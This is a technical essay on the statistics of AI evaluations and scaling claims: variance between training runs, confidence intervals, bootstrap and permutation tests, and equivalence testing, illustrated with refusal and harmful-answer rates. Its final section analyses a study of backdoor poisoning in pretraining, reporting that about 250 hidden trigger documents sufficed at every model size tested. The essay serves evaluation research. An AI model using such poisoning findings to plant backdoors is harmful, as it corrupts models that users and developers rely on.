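Requests are often not independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. Allowing for this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Safety tests can have the same structure. Chang and colleagues' prompts include 1,212 that combine 300 harmful requests with 91 jailbreak templates, so a model that is vulnerable to one template will tend to fail on many prompts.

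Survey statisticians use a simple formula for such groups. If each group has k prompts and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

1 + (k − 1) × ρ

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, applied this to arithmetic questions generated from templates, where ρ was about 0.74. With ten questions per template, the formula gives a standard error 2.8 times as large as for independent questions. Qiu also measured the effect directly by drawing many tests of 100 questions. Scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the questions came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten.

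The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is less reliable on small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true scores and found that, with 100 questions, the interval contained the true score 92.5% of the time. That shortfall is modest, but the interval is useless when the observed score is 0% or 100%. For example, a model that gives no harmful answers to 50 requests gets a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. When there are no harmful answers, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is 3.84 ÷ (number of requests + 3.84), which is 7.1% for 50 requests.

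Researchers sometimes lower the temperature to make scores more repeatable. Miller advises against this unless they want to study the model at low temperature, because it changes the model's behaviour. A model that refuses a request 51% of the time at normal temperature may always refuse it at a lower one. Clustered and paired standard errors take only a few lines of code, and *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that calculates them from ordinary evaluation results.

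### One formula for runs and prompts

The prompts that one trained model answers also form a group, because a strict model refuses more often across all of them. In the team's example, the correlation within this group is only about 0.013, but the group has 500 members, so the formula above gives a standard error about 2.7 times what the team would get by treating the 500 results as independent.

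The earlier formula for the variance of a single dot can be extended to designs with several runs. Suppose a team uses n pretraining runs at one size, fine-tunes each of them m times and gives every fine-tuned model q prompts. The standard error (SE) of the average over all of them is given by

SE² = P/n + F/(nm) + E/(nmq)

- P is the variance between pretraining runs.
- F is the variance between fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained model.
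- E is the evaluation variance of a single prompt.

For the hypothetical team, P is 3.2² and F is 2.4². With an average rate of 14%, E is about 1,200 squared percentage points. One run has a standard error of 4.3 points with 500 prompts and 4.0 with 50,000. Three pretraining runs with 500 prompts each would reduce the standard error to about 2.5 points.

That last figure assumes new prompts for every run, but in practice all the runs usually get the same ones. Adding runs then averages out the noise from sampling answers but not the noise from the choice of prompts, and the standard error could be as high as 2.8. Wang, who separated prediction noise from data noise, points out that repeating the training cannot reveal this problem, since every run is tested on the same questions.

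Shared prompts still help when comparing sizes, because an unusually hard set affects all the models and its effect partly cancels out. Wang calculates the benefit for a test with 164 coding questions. For two typical models that solve about half of them, the difference in scores has a standard error of 6 points if the analysis ignores that both answered the same questions. Comparing the models question by question reduces it to 4 points, and also averaging many answers per question reduces it to 1 or 2. These steps make the comparison of two checkpoints more precise but don't change P and F.

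Chang and colleagues estimated each source of variation in refusal for their 1-billion-parameter models. The standard deviation was 2.7 points between pretraining runs and 2.1 points between fine-tuning runs. Sampling noise added only 0.15 points, because each model gave 20 answers to each of more than 3,000 prompts. Together these give the standard error of 3.44 points for a single model. The table shows the standard error for other designs.

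| Pretraining runs | Fine-tuning runs on each | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.44 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.93 |
| 1 | unlimited | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.69 |
| 12 | 1 | 1.0 |

Two models from separate pretraining runs give a better estimate than four from the same run. To reduce the error to 1 point, a team needs at least eight pretraining runs, however often it repeats the fine-tuning.

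The split between P and F is uncertain. The 95% interval for the difference between the two variances includes zero, so fine-tuning might matter as much as pretraining. The figures also change with the property. For the rate of unnecessary refusals on harmless requests, the standard deviations were 4.1 points for pretraining and 1.9 for fine-tuning. A single model's standard error was 4.51 points, and getting it below 2 would take six pretraining runs instead of three.

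Cost affects the best design too. At about 745 processor-hours for a pretraining run and 30 for a fine-tuning run, going from one to four fine-tuning runs on each of three pretrained models would cost 270 extra hours and reduce the standard error from 1.99 to 1.69 points. A fourth pretraining run, fine-tuned once, would reduce it only to 1.72 and cost 775 hours. If evaluation is cheap, the most efficient number of fine-tuning runs per pretraining run is

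m = √((cost of a pretraining run ÷ cost of a fine-tuning run) × (F ÷ P))

With these numbers, m is 3.9, or about four. The formula helps only a team that can afford several pretraining runs.

### The price of having only a few runs

So far the standard deviation between runs has been a known number. A team usually has to estimate it from the same few runs whose average it is reporting, and a small sample can easily make it look too small. Statisticians allow for this by replacing the factor 1.96 with a larger one from the t distribution:

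95% interval = average ± t × (standard deviation ÷ √n)

Here n is the number of independent runs. If each pretraining run has several fine-tuning runs, the team averages the fine-tuning runs within each pretraining run, and n is the number of pretraining runs. The table uses a standard deviation of 3.44 points. Its last column shows how often a supposed 95% interval would contain the true average if the team used 1.96 for every n.

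| Runs | t | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) | Actual coverage with 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | 2.43 | ±30.9 | 70% |
| 3 | 4.30 | 1.99 | ±8.6 | 81% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.54 | ±4.3 | 88% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 1.09 | ±2.5 | 92% |

Two runs alone provide almost no information about the average. Adding a third run cuts the width of the confidence interval by more than two thirds, and going from three runs to five halves the remaining width. In both cases, most of the gain comes from a better estimate of the standard deviation.

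A scaling claim depends on the difference between sizes, which is harder to measure than one average. The sample-size formula that *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* used for fine-tuning runs also works here, with 0.84 in place of 1.28 for 80% power. Detecting a 5-point difference between two sizes, with a standard deviation of 3.44 points at each, requires 7.4 runs per size, rounded up to eight. The formula assumes that the standard deviation is known, and using the t distribution instead raises the number to nine.

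| True difference between two sizes (points) | Runs needed at each size for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4 |
| 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 22 |
| 2 | 48 |

With three runs at each size, the chance of detecting a 5-point difference is only about 28%. Miller similarly calculates for prompts that about 970 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two models. That is enough to compare two particular checkpoints, but to establish the same difference between two training recipes, a team would also need 22 models of each size.

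These figures are based on measurements from one family of 1-billion-parameter models, so a team that uses them to plan its study should check the assumed standard deviation as soon as it has a few runs of its own.

### Pooling the variance across sizes

A team with three runs at each of four sizes has twelve runs in total, and it can use all of them to estimate one standard deviation. It calculates the variance at each size around that size's own average, then takes a weighted mean:

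pooled variance = sum of (runs − 1) × variance at each size ÷ sum of (runs − 1)

Each size contributes two degrees of freedom, so the pooled estimate of the standard deviation has eight instead of two. The t multiplier falls from 4.30 to 2.31. If the standard deviation is still 3.44 points, the interval for each size shrinks from ±8.6 to ±4.6 points without any new training. The chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two sizes rises to about 35%.

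Pooling the standard deviation across sizes requires assuming that runs vary equally at every size. Suppose the true standard deviation is 6 points at the smallest size and 2 at the other three. The pooled value will tend to be about 3.5, so the error bars will be equal at every size, but much too narrow for the smallest model and too wide for the rest.

The available measurements give reason for concern. For one recipe, Chang and colleagues had twelve fine-tuned models at each of three sizes, built on three pretraining runs per size. The table gives the range of the models' average non-refusal rates, based on the judge's labels.

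| Model size | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 74.6% | 80.5% | 5.9 |
| 300 million | 63.5% | 77.5% | 14.0 |
| 1 billion | 46.2% | 51.9% | 5.7 |

The range at 300 million parameters is more than twice that at the other sizes. One odd run could explain this, since there are only three pretraining runs per size, and some of the smaller runs may not have finished their learning-rate schedule. But a team that pooled these sizes would be assuming that the spread between runs is the same at each size, and its own data are a reason to doubt that.

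Pooling standard deviations across sizes also works poorly when some rates are close to 0% or 100%, because those rates have little room to vary in one direction. If the average rate falls from 20% to 1% across the sizes, the standard deviations are unlikely to be equal. Analysing the logarithm of the odds, p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the rate, often makes the spreads more similar. If runs at some sizes split into two groups, no pooled standard deviation will describe them properly.

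A sensible report gives the standard deviation for each model size next to the pooled one. If the conclusion holds only with the pooled value, readers should know that.

### The Multi-Bootstrap

The t interval accounts for variation between runs, but not for the choice of prompts when all runs share them. The Multi-Bootstrap, which Sellam and colleagues developed for their 25 BERT models, accounts for both. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from existing data. The procedure for one model size is as follows.

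1. Make a table of results with one row per pretraining run and one column per prompt. If a pretraining run has several fine-tuning runs, average their results in each cell.
2. Draw as many rows as the table has, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear twice or more and others drop out.
3. Draw the same number of columns as in the original table in the same way.
4. Average the results for the drawn runs on the drawn prompts.
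5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a thousand times or more. The standard deviation of these averages estimates the standard error, and the middle 95% of them gives an approximate confidence interval.

To compare two conditions, the researcher calculates both averages in each round and records the difference. The share of rounds in which the difference has the wrong sign is a one-sided p-value. In a paired design, such as the BERT models before and after the extra training on swapped pronouns, both conditions use the same drawn runs. In an unpaired design, such as a comparison of model sizes, the researcher draws runs separately for each condition but uses the same drawn prompts for both.

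Resampling only the runs or only the test items can be misleading. When Sellam and colleagues compared their two ways of reducing gender bias, resampling both gave a p-value of 0.132, resampling only the runs gave 0.005, and resampling only the 60 occupations in the test gave 0.053. The value of 0.005 applies to new runs tested on the same 60 occupations, so using it to draw conclusions about occupations in general would greatly overstate the evidence.

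The mathematical justification for the bootstrap requires large numbers of both runs and prompts. With three runs, drawing with replacement can produce only ten distinct sets. The chance of drawing the lowest run three times is 1 in 27, or 3.7%, and the same is true of the highest. A 95% interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so, ignoring prompt noise, it stretches from the lowest run to the highest. It misses the true average whenever all three runs land on the same side of it, which happens a quarter of the time if runs scatter symmetrically around that average. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true average only 75% of the time.

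The p-values are misleading in the same way. If all three large models score below all three small ones, every bootstrap round will show a difference in the same direction, and the software will report a p-value below 0.001. But if size made no difference, all three large models would still score below all three small ones one time in 20 by chance.

Qiu's results show how quickly this kind of bootstrap becomes less reliable with fewer repositories. In a test of AI systems that repair software, each evaluation had 40 tasks drawn from eight, four, two or one code repositories. Intervals made by resampling whole repositories should have contained the true score 95% of the time, but they contained it 91%, 82%, 53% and 0% of the time, respectively. With a single repository, the method always draws the same one, so it has no variation to measure. The same would happen with a single training run.

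With three to five runs per size, a t interval is usually the better choice if the scores do not split into groups. The Multi-Bootstrap becomes useful with a dozen or more runs and a limited set of prompts.

### Why a shared seed number does not pair two sizes

If a team trains each model size with seeds 1, 2 and 3, it can't treat the small and large models that share a seed as a matched pair. The seed only determines a sequence of random numbers, and the software uses that sequence differently in each network. For example, if the software fills a table of weights row by row, the fifth number goes in the second row of a table with four columns but in the first row of a table with six. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* states in a footnote that the initial weights from one seed have no meaningful relation between model sizes.

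Training two model sizes on data in the same order is unlikely to help much, since sharing the data order did not make even models of the same size detectably more alike.

Pairing by seed number also reduces precision. With three runs at each size, a paired t-test has two degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 4.30, whereas an unpaired test has four degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.78. A real pairing would more than make up for this by removing variance that the two models share, but runs matched only by seed number have no shared variance to remove.

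### Which bars to draw

Error bars of very different lengths can come from the same data. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats one training stage with three seeds and reports accuracies of 69.2%, 67.7% and 67.2% on a trivia test. The average is 68.0%. Four common ways to draw the bar give these results:

| Bar | Range | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Average ± one standard deviation | 67.0% to 69.1% | How far apart single runs tend to be |
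| Average ± one standard error | 67.4% to 68.6% | How precise the average is, without the t multiplier |
| Lowest to highest run | 67.2% to 69.2% | The results that these three runs happened to give |
| 95% t interval | 65.4% to 70.6% | Where the true average could plausibly be |

With three runs, the t interval is more than four times as long as a bar of one standard error on either side of the measured average. The shorter bar contains the true average only 58% of the time, so two such bars that do not overlap are weak evidence of a difference.

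As a team adds runs, the standard error shrinks, the standard deviation settles near its true value, and the band from the lowest to the highest score tends to widen. For normally distributed scores, that band covers on average 1.7 standard deviations with three runs and 3.1 with ten, so a study with more runs looks noisier. Most plots have different numbers of runs at different model sizes, so these bands are not comparable across sizes. With so few runs, a t interval next to the individual scores gives readers the most information.

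A confidence interval for each model size does not directly show whether two sizes differ. For independent runs, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. Two 95% intervals can overlap a little even when the difference is statistically significant, so a paper should report an interval for the difference itself.

Under a conference checklist printed in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), authors should say which source of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated them and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. They should also avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as a negative error rate. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* follows this advice well. It states that its standard deviations are neither confidence intervals nor significance tests,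 and that its three seeds share their earlier training stages, so they do not show how much the whole procedure varies.

### When only one large run is affordable

Teams that can't repeat their largest model can borrow its variance between runs from smaller sizes. Suppose the hypothetical team has three runs at 1 billion parameters, three at 8 billion and one at 70 billion, and the two smaller sizes have a pooled standard deviation of 4 points. If the 70-billion recipe varies by the same amount, the difference between its single run and the average at 1 billion has a standard error of

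4 × √(1 + 1/3) = 4.6 points

The pooled estimate has four degrees of freedom, so the 95% interval for the difference is about ±12.8 points. The 9-point drop in the team's original plot would be well within that margin. More runs at the small sizes would improve the estimate of the standard deviation, but they would not reduce the 1 under the square root, which comes from the single large run.

The team can also estimate F directly by fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model several times. Then only the estimate of P has to come from smaller models.

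It is unclear how well a borrowed variance works. In Qiu's software-repair test, results from three earlier systems were enough to predict how much grouping the tasks would increase the spread of scores for a typical new system. But the increase varied considerably between systems, and Qiu cautions that the study does not show that a value estimated for one model can be used for another. Borrowing a variance across model sizes requires a larger extrapolation.

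The 35-billion-parameter model whose fine-tuning runs differed so widely is a mixture of experts, and *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* leaves open whether this design increases the variation. If it does, an estimate of variation from small models that always use all their parameters might be too low for a mixture of experts.

Since the borrowed value may be wrong, the team should report how wrong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose the gap between 1 and 70 billion parameters were 15 points instead of 9. If the team treats the small models' standard deviation of 4 points as known, the gap would remain significant as long as the standard deviation at 70 billion was below about 7.3 points. That is less than twice the borrowed value, and the ranges in Chang and colleagues' models differed by more than a factor of two between neighbouring sizes. Readers who consider a standard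 deviation of 7.3 points plausible will not be convinced by the trend.

The error bar at 70 billion parameters should look different from the others on the plot, for example with a dashed line. The caption could read: "We did one run at 70 billion parameters. The dashed bar assumes the same variance between runs as at 1 and 8 billion, an assumption we did not test."

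## Testing for a trend with three to five model sizes

Error bars show how precisely a study measured the average at each model size. A trend is a pattern across those averages, and with only three to five of them, chance often produces a pattern that looks convincing.

### How often noise puts the scores in order

Suppose that size has no effect, a team trains one model at each of k sizes, and scores scatter in the same way at every size. Every order of the scores is then equally likely. There are k! possible orders (k × (k − 1) × … × 1), and only two of them are perfect, one that rises at every step and one that falls at every step:

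chance of a perfectly ordered plot = 2 ÷ k!

| Model sizes | Possible orders | Perfect in either direction | Perfect in one predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 24 |
| 5 | 120 | 1 in 60 | 1 in 120 |

The rates in the hypothetical team's first plot fall at each step, from 18% to 14% to 9%, but noise alone would produce a steady rise or fall across three rates a third of the time. If the team had predicted a fall in advance, the chance of noise matching that prediction would still be one in six.

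These odds change if scores vary more between runs at some sizes than at others. With three sizes, a plot is ordered whenever the middle model's score lies between the other two. Noise would produce an ordered plot about half the time if the middle size scored almost the same on every run while the other two varied widely, and almost never if the middle size varied far more than the others.

### Exact permutation tests

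An exact permutation test uses the same counting. It assigns the measured scores to the models in every possible way and calculates the strength of the trend each time. The p-value is the share of assignments with a trend at least as strong as the one observed. The test doesn't require scores to follow a bell curve or the trend to be a straight line.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, applied this test to small families of models. They asked models to forecast quantities such as a nation's treasury in a simulated strategy game. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, instead of parameter counts, but the statistics are the same. They measured the trend with Spearman's rho, the correlation between two rankings, which runs from −1 to 1. Across 28 models, more capable ones tended to make worse long-range forecasts (rho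 = −0.42).

To check that this wasn't just a difference between developers, the researchers repeated the test within single companies, using the quantities that often decline. Ten OpenAI models gave a rho of −0.80. Ten models have about 3.6 million possible orders, so the researchers drew 200,000 at random and got a p-value of 0.008. Five Anthropic models gave a rho of −0.82, but the p-value over all 120 orders was 0.13. The correlations are almost the same, and the p-values differ mainly because the number of models differs.

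The paper wrongly describes 0.13 as the lowest p-value that five models can give. Its own formula for the minimum, 2 ÷ N!, gives 0.017 for five models. Two of the Anthropic models have the same capability score, so swapping them doesn't change the result, which raises the minimum to 4 ÷ 120, or 0.033. The p-value was 0.13 because 16 of the 120 orders were at least as extreme as the real one. The trend in the Anthropic models runs in the same direction as in the OpenAI models, but five models could have given stronger evidence than these did.

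With five sizes and one run at each, only a perfect order gives a two-sided p-value below 0.05. If a single pair of neighbouring sizes is out of order, the p-value is 0.083. The lowest possible two-sided p-value is 0.083 with four sizes and 0.33 with three. A team that preregistered the direction of the trend can use a one-sided test, which halves these values, so a perfect order at four sizes gives 0.042.

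A permutation test also treats every model as separate evidence, so near-duplicates make the p-value too small. Two of the Mistral models in the study were the same checkpoint, and other models were variants of a single release. When Merrill and colleagues kept only the most capable model from each of 16 release lineages, the overall rho strengthened from −0.42 to −0.68, but it could easily have weakened. A study of model size needs the same check if it plots both a base model and a chat model from the same pretraining run.

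### Searching through several metrics

Safety papers often score the same models on many metrics, such as refusals, jailbreaks and bias. If ten metrics were independent and size affected none of them, the chance that at least one would be perfectly ordered across four sizes is

1 − (11/12)^10 = 58%

If a paper reports ten independent metrics and model size affects none of them, the chance that at least one rises or falls at every step in size is 98% with three sizes and 15% with five. A paper that highlights the one metric with a clean trend may therefore be reporting noise, even if every number in it is correct.

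The simplest correction for testing several metrics is to divide the significance threshold by the number of metrics. With ten metrics, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.005. In a two-sided permutation test with one run per size, the smallest possible p-value is 2/120, or about 0.017, with five sizes and 2/720, or about 0.003, with six, so a test needs at least six sizes to meet that threshold. A team with fewer sizes is better off naming one main metric in advance and treating the others as exploratory.

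But metrics from the same models are rarely independent. An unusually strict 8-billion-parameter model will probably refuse more often on every harmful-request test. If ten metrics always ranked the models identically, the chance of finding one ordered by size would drop back to 1 in 12, but whenever one was ordered, all ten would be. Agreement between related metrics is therefore weaker evidence of a trend than it looks.

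Merrill and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about whether to treat its six question types as independent. More capable models did worse on all four types where declines are common, and better on the other two. The main text gives this exact split a probability of 1 in 64, as if the six directions were independent coin flips. An appendix rightly gives no such probability, because the questions concern the same simulated worlds and the errors tend to go together.

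The choice of metric reversed the direction of the trend, as it did in the reanalysis of *The Hot Mess of AI*. Scoring the predicted range of outcomes as a whole gave a rho of −0.51 between capability and accuracy. Converting the same forecasts into probabilities of exceeding a threshold and scoring those gave a rho of +0.50. Both p-values were below 0.01.

### Fitting a line to a few dots

Many papers report the correlation between score and size, or the p-value of a fitted line, usually with size on a logarithmic axis. With so few dots, the correlation has to be very strong to be statistically significant:

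| Model sizes, one run each | Correlation needed for a two-sided p-value below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.997 |
| 4 | 0.950 |
| 5 | 0.878 |

The team's first three rates happen to pass the test, because their correlation with the logarithm of model size is −0.9987, which gives a p-value of 0.033. When the team adds its fourth model, with 30 billion parameters and a rate of 16%, the correlation weakens to −0.79 and the p-value rises to 0.21.

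The p-value for three dots is fragile because the test estimates the noise only from the dots' scatter around the line. In the first plot, that scatter is about a third of a point. The runs' actual standard deviation is 4.3 points, including evaluation noise, and using it gives a p-value of 0.14 for the same slope. The dots lie closer to the line than they normally would with evaluation noise alone, so the close fit is mostly luck.

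This test also has very little power. Suppose the true averages lie on a straight line and differ by 9 points between the smallest and largest models. One run at each of three sizes would give a significant correlation only about 10% of the time. If size had no effect, this would still happen 5% of the time, so a significant result is only about twice as likely with a real trend as without one.

### What repeated runs add

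With three runs at each of three sizes, there are far more possible arrangements. Nine scores can be divided into three labelled groups of three in

9! ÷ (3! × 3! × 3!) = 1,680

ways. If size has no effect and the runs are independent, these are all equally likely. Only two arrangements separate the sizes completely and in order, so the chance of that is about 1 in 840, compared with 1 in 3 for single runs.

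The Jonckheere–Terpstra test, developed in the 1950s, uses all of these arrangements. Penn State's *Safety and Efficacy (Phase II) Studies*, a course page on drug trials, describes it as a sum of comparisons between every pair of dose groups. For model sizes, the researcher compares every pair of runs from different sizes and counts the pairs that differ in the predicted direction, with each tie counting as half.

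Suppose the hypothetical team pretrains and fine-tunes three new models at each of its original sizes and gets these rates of harmful answers:

| Model size | Rates in the three runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 22%, 14%, 18% | 18% |
| 8 billion | 17%, 10%, 15% | 14% |
| 70 billion | 13%, 6%, 8% | 9% |

The 8-billion model has the lower rate in 7 of its 9 comparisons with the 1-billion model. The 70-billion model has the lower rate in all 9 comparisons with the 1-billion model and in 8 of 9 with the 8-billion model. The test statistic, J, is 7 + 9 + 8 = 24 out of a possible 27. If size made no difference, J would average 13.5.

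Of the 1,680 arrangements, 18 give a J of 24 or more, so the one-sided p-value is 18 ÷ 1,680, or 0.011, and the two-sided p-value is 0.021. With three runs at each of three sizes, J must be at least 22 for a one-sided p-value below 0.05 and at least 23 for a two-sided one.

Software often uses an approximation based on the normal distribution. J has a standard deviation of 4.5 here, according to the formulas in *The FREQ Procedure*, part of the manual for the SAS statistics package. That puts J 2.33 standard deviations above its average, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.010. The approximation is close in this case, but SAS can also run the exact test, and there is no reason to avoid it with only nine numbers.

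The averages in the table are the same as the rates in the team's first plot, so a fitted line has the same slope, a fall of 4.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. The p-value is now 0.016, half what it was with three dots. The evidence has improved more than that suggests, because the test now estimates the noise from repeated runs, at about 3.5 points. The earlier estimate was a third of a point only because the three dots happened to fall almost on a line. If the true averages were 18%, 14% and 9%, this design would detect the slope about 60% of the time, compared with 10% for the first design.

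All of this requires the runs to be independent. If the three runs at each size are fine-tuned from one pretrained model, they are not independent evidence about the whole training recipe, and noise would still put the averages for the three sizes in increasing or decreasing order a third of the time.

### When every step has to go the same way

Rejecting "size makes no difference" doesn't establish a monotone trend. Suppose the true average scores at four sizes are 10, 18, 15 and 21, with three runs at each size and so little noise that scores from different sizes never overlap. The larger model scores higher in 45 of the 54 comparisons between runs at different sizes, because five of the six pairs of sizes are in the right order. The one-sided Jonckheere–Terpstra p-value is 0.005. The test correctly rejects "no difference", but the true average falls between the second and third sizes.

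Romano and Wolf (2013), in *Testing for monotonicity in expected asset returns*, studied the same problem in finance, where researchers want to know whether average returns rise steadily with some characteristic of an investment, such as its risk. Researchers usually compared only the highest and lowest groups. Romano and Wolf point out that this can be misleading, because returns might stay flat or fall between those groups. To establish a strictly rising pattern, a study has to show a significant rise at every step.

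The recommended method is to calculate a t statistic (the difference divided by its standard error) for each step between adjacent model sizes, then test the smallest one. If it passes an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level, the study has established the pattern. The threshold does not need to become stricter as the number of steps grows, because the claim fails if any step fails.

The difficulty is getting every step to pass. If each of three steps has 80% power and the steps are independent, all three pass only

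0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%

of the time. Neighbouring steps are not quite independent, because they share a size. An unusually high average at the second size makes the first step look larger and the next one smaller. With equal numbers of runs, this lowers the chance to about 46%.

In the team's nine runs, the overall trend is significant, but neither step between sizes is. With the pooled standard deviation, the one-sided p-value is 0.12 for the step from 1 to 8 billion parameters and 0.08 for the step from 8 to 70 billion. The team can report that harmful answers tend to become rarer with size over this range, but it hasn't shown that they become rarer at each step.

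More steps make a monotone claim more impressive but harder to prove. In one of Romano and Wolf's simulations, the same total rise almost always passed the test when they divided it into five steps, but passed less than 5% of the time when they divided it into ten. They also warn that choosing the number of groups after looking at the data invalidates the tests, which is another reason to fix the list of sizes in advance.

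An earlier test by Patton and Timmermann (2010) has more power, but only because it assumes that the pattern never changes direction. Its null hypothesis is that returns are flat or falling, and its alternative is that they rise at every step, which leaves out mixed patterns. Suppose two of three steps are steep and the third is flat. If the steps are independent, Romano and Wolf's analysis implies that this test will wrongly declare a rise at every step up to 0.05^(1/3), or 37%, of the time. When the whole pattern is flat, the three estimated steps rarely all rise by chance, so the test can use a lenient threshold for each one. When two steps are sure to pass, the test makes a false claim whenever the flat third step passes that lenient threshold.

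### Matching the test to the claim

The main methods support different claims:

| Method | What it assumes | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line on log size | The same change for every tenfold increase, with similar, roughly bell-shaped scatter at every size | A slope claim |
| Spearman or Jonckheere–Terpstra test | Independent models or runs, with the same distribution of scores at every size if size has no effect | An overall tendency to rise or fall |
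| Test of every adjacent step | Enough runs to estimate the noise in each step | A monotone claim over the tested sizes |
| Order-constrained fit | Averages that never reverse direction | Better estimates of the averages, if the assumption is true |

If theory or earlier evidence justifies a straight line, a slope test is the most efficient choice. A straight line with a negative slope falls at every step, so the monotone claim follows from the assumption. Using the logarithm of parameter count matters because on an ordinary axis, 1 and 8 billion parameters are close together and 70 billion is far away, so the slope mostly reflects the difference between the largest model and the average of the other two.

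Rank tests make fewer assumptions but ignore how large the differences are. Data from *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) illustrate the contrast. The paper fine-tuned Qwen3 models under three settings of a training parameter, k, and measured how much more accurate each model was with supporting context than with conflicting context. Between the lowest and highest settings, this gap grew by 42.8 points at 0.6 billion parameters, 25.6 at 1.7 billion, 23.3 at 4 billion, 23.6 at 8 billion and 18.0 at 14 billion.

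The effect seems to shrink with model size, but the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models are out of order by 0.3 points. A linear fit on log size gives a correlation of −0.90 and a p-value of 0.036. The rank correlation is also −0.90, but its exact p-value is 0.083. Much of the difference between the two p-values comes from the smallest model. Without it, the linear fit's p-value rises to 0.14. A careful report would call this a possible trend and show all five values.

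The paper's tests concern k, not model size. They treat four subject domains as repeated blocks, and the expected trend was significant in 9 of 10 comparisons. This supports the paper's conclusion that the trends hold across domains, but it does not show that new training runs would give the same result, because one trained model can behave similarly in all four domains.

An order-constrained fit finds the curve closest to the data among those that never reverse direction. For the team's four single runs of 18%, 14%, 16% and 9%, it replaces the two middle values with their average and gives 18%, 15%, 15% and 9%. This can reduce noise if the true averages are ordered. But the fitted curve is ordered whatever the data, so it is not evidence of a monotone trend.

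Some tests instead take a monotone pattern as the null hypothesis and look for evidence against it. Romano and Wolf leave these out because failing to reject a hypothesis never establishes it. The team's 2-point rise between 8 and 30 billion parameters is small compared with its standard error of about 6 points, so such a test would not reject a monotone fall, but it would not reject many other patterns either.

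### Showing that size makes little difference

A claim that a property shows no trend with model size needs an equivalence test with a margin chosen in advance. According to *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026), treating a p-value of 0.05 or more as proof of "no effect" is one of the most widespread mistakes in scientific papers. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends basing the margin on the smallest effect that anyone would care about.

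*Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine. Patients with lower back pain mark their pain on a 100-millimetre line, and they start to say they feel "slightly better" at a difference of about 9 millimetres. A safety team could look for a similar threshold, such as the smallest change in the rate of harmful answers that would alter a decision to release a model.

A small margin is expensive. Suppose that two sizes have exactly the same true average, runs have the 3.44-point standard deviation that Chang and colleagues measured for refusal, and the margin is 3 points. For an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence, the team needs

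2 × ((1.645 + 1.28) × 3.44 ÷ 3)² ≈ 23

runs at each size. The 1.645 corresponds to the two one-sided tests at the 5% level and the 1.28 to 80% power when the true difference is zero. With a margin of 6 points, six or seven runs would be enough.

With more than two sizes, a nearly flat slope isn't enough to show that all sizes perform about equally. Averages of 10, 20, 20 and 10 at four evenly spaced sizes have a slope of zero, but size clearly matters. To claim that all four sizes perform about equally, the team has to show that the 90% interval for each of the six pairs lies inside the margins. As with adjacent steps, the threshold needs no correction for the number of comparisons, but requiring every pair to pass lowers the chance of supporting the claim.

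### Poisoned documents and model size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) make a well-known claim of no trend in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. In a poisoning attack, someone hides malicious documents in a model's training data so that the model misbehaves when a certain phrase appears. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data. Larger models usually train on more text, so an attacker would need more malicious documents, making these models harder to attack.

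Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They trained each of the eight combinations of model and data size with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three seeds for each, for a total of 72 models, which is unusually thorough for pretraining experiments.

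The attack was meant to make the models produce gibberish. The researchers counted it as a success if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, rose by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

These results are strong evidence against the fixed-percentage theory. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the 600-million-parameter model, so under that theory it should have needed more than 20 times as many poisoned documents. But the number needed was between 100 and 250 at every size, so it could have changed by a factor of at most 2.5. If the number needed grows as a power of the amount of text, the exponent is below about 0.3, whereas a fixed percentage would require an exponent of 1.

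Variation between seeds is unlikely to overturn this result. Three successes in three runs at one model size show, with 95% confidence, only that the attack works at least 37% of the time. But the study has 24 runs with 250 documents across the eight combinations. If all 24 succeeded and the success rate is the same for every combination, that rate is at least 88%, with the same confidence.

The paper also makes a stronger claim, that attack success "remains constant across all model sizes", but the evidence for it is weaker. The plots show the average of three seeds with a band from the lowest to the highest run, and the paper points out that the bands overlap, especially with 500 documents. The pretraining comparison has no equivalence margin. If two sizes differed by one standard deviation, the ranges of three runs each would still overlap about 73% of the time, and if they differed by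 two, 38% of the time.

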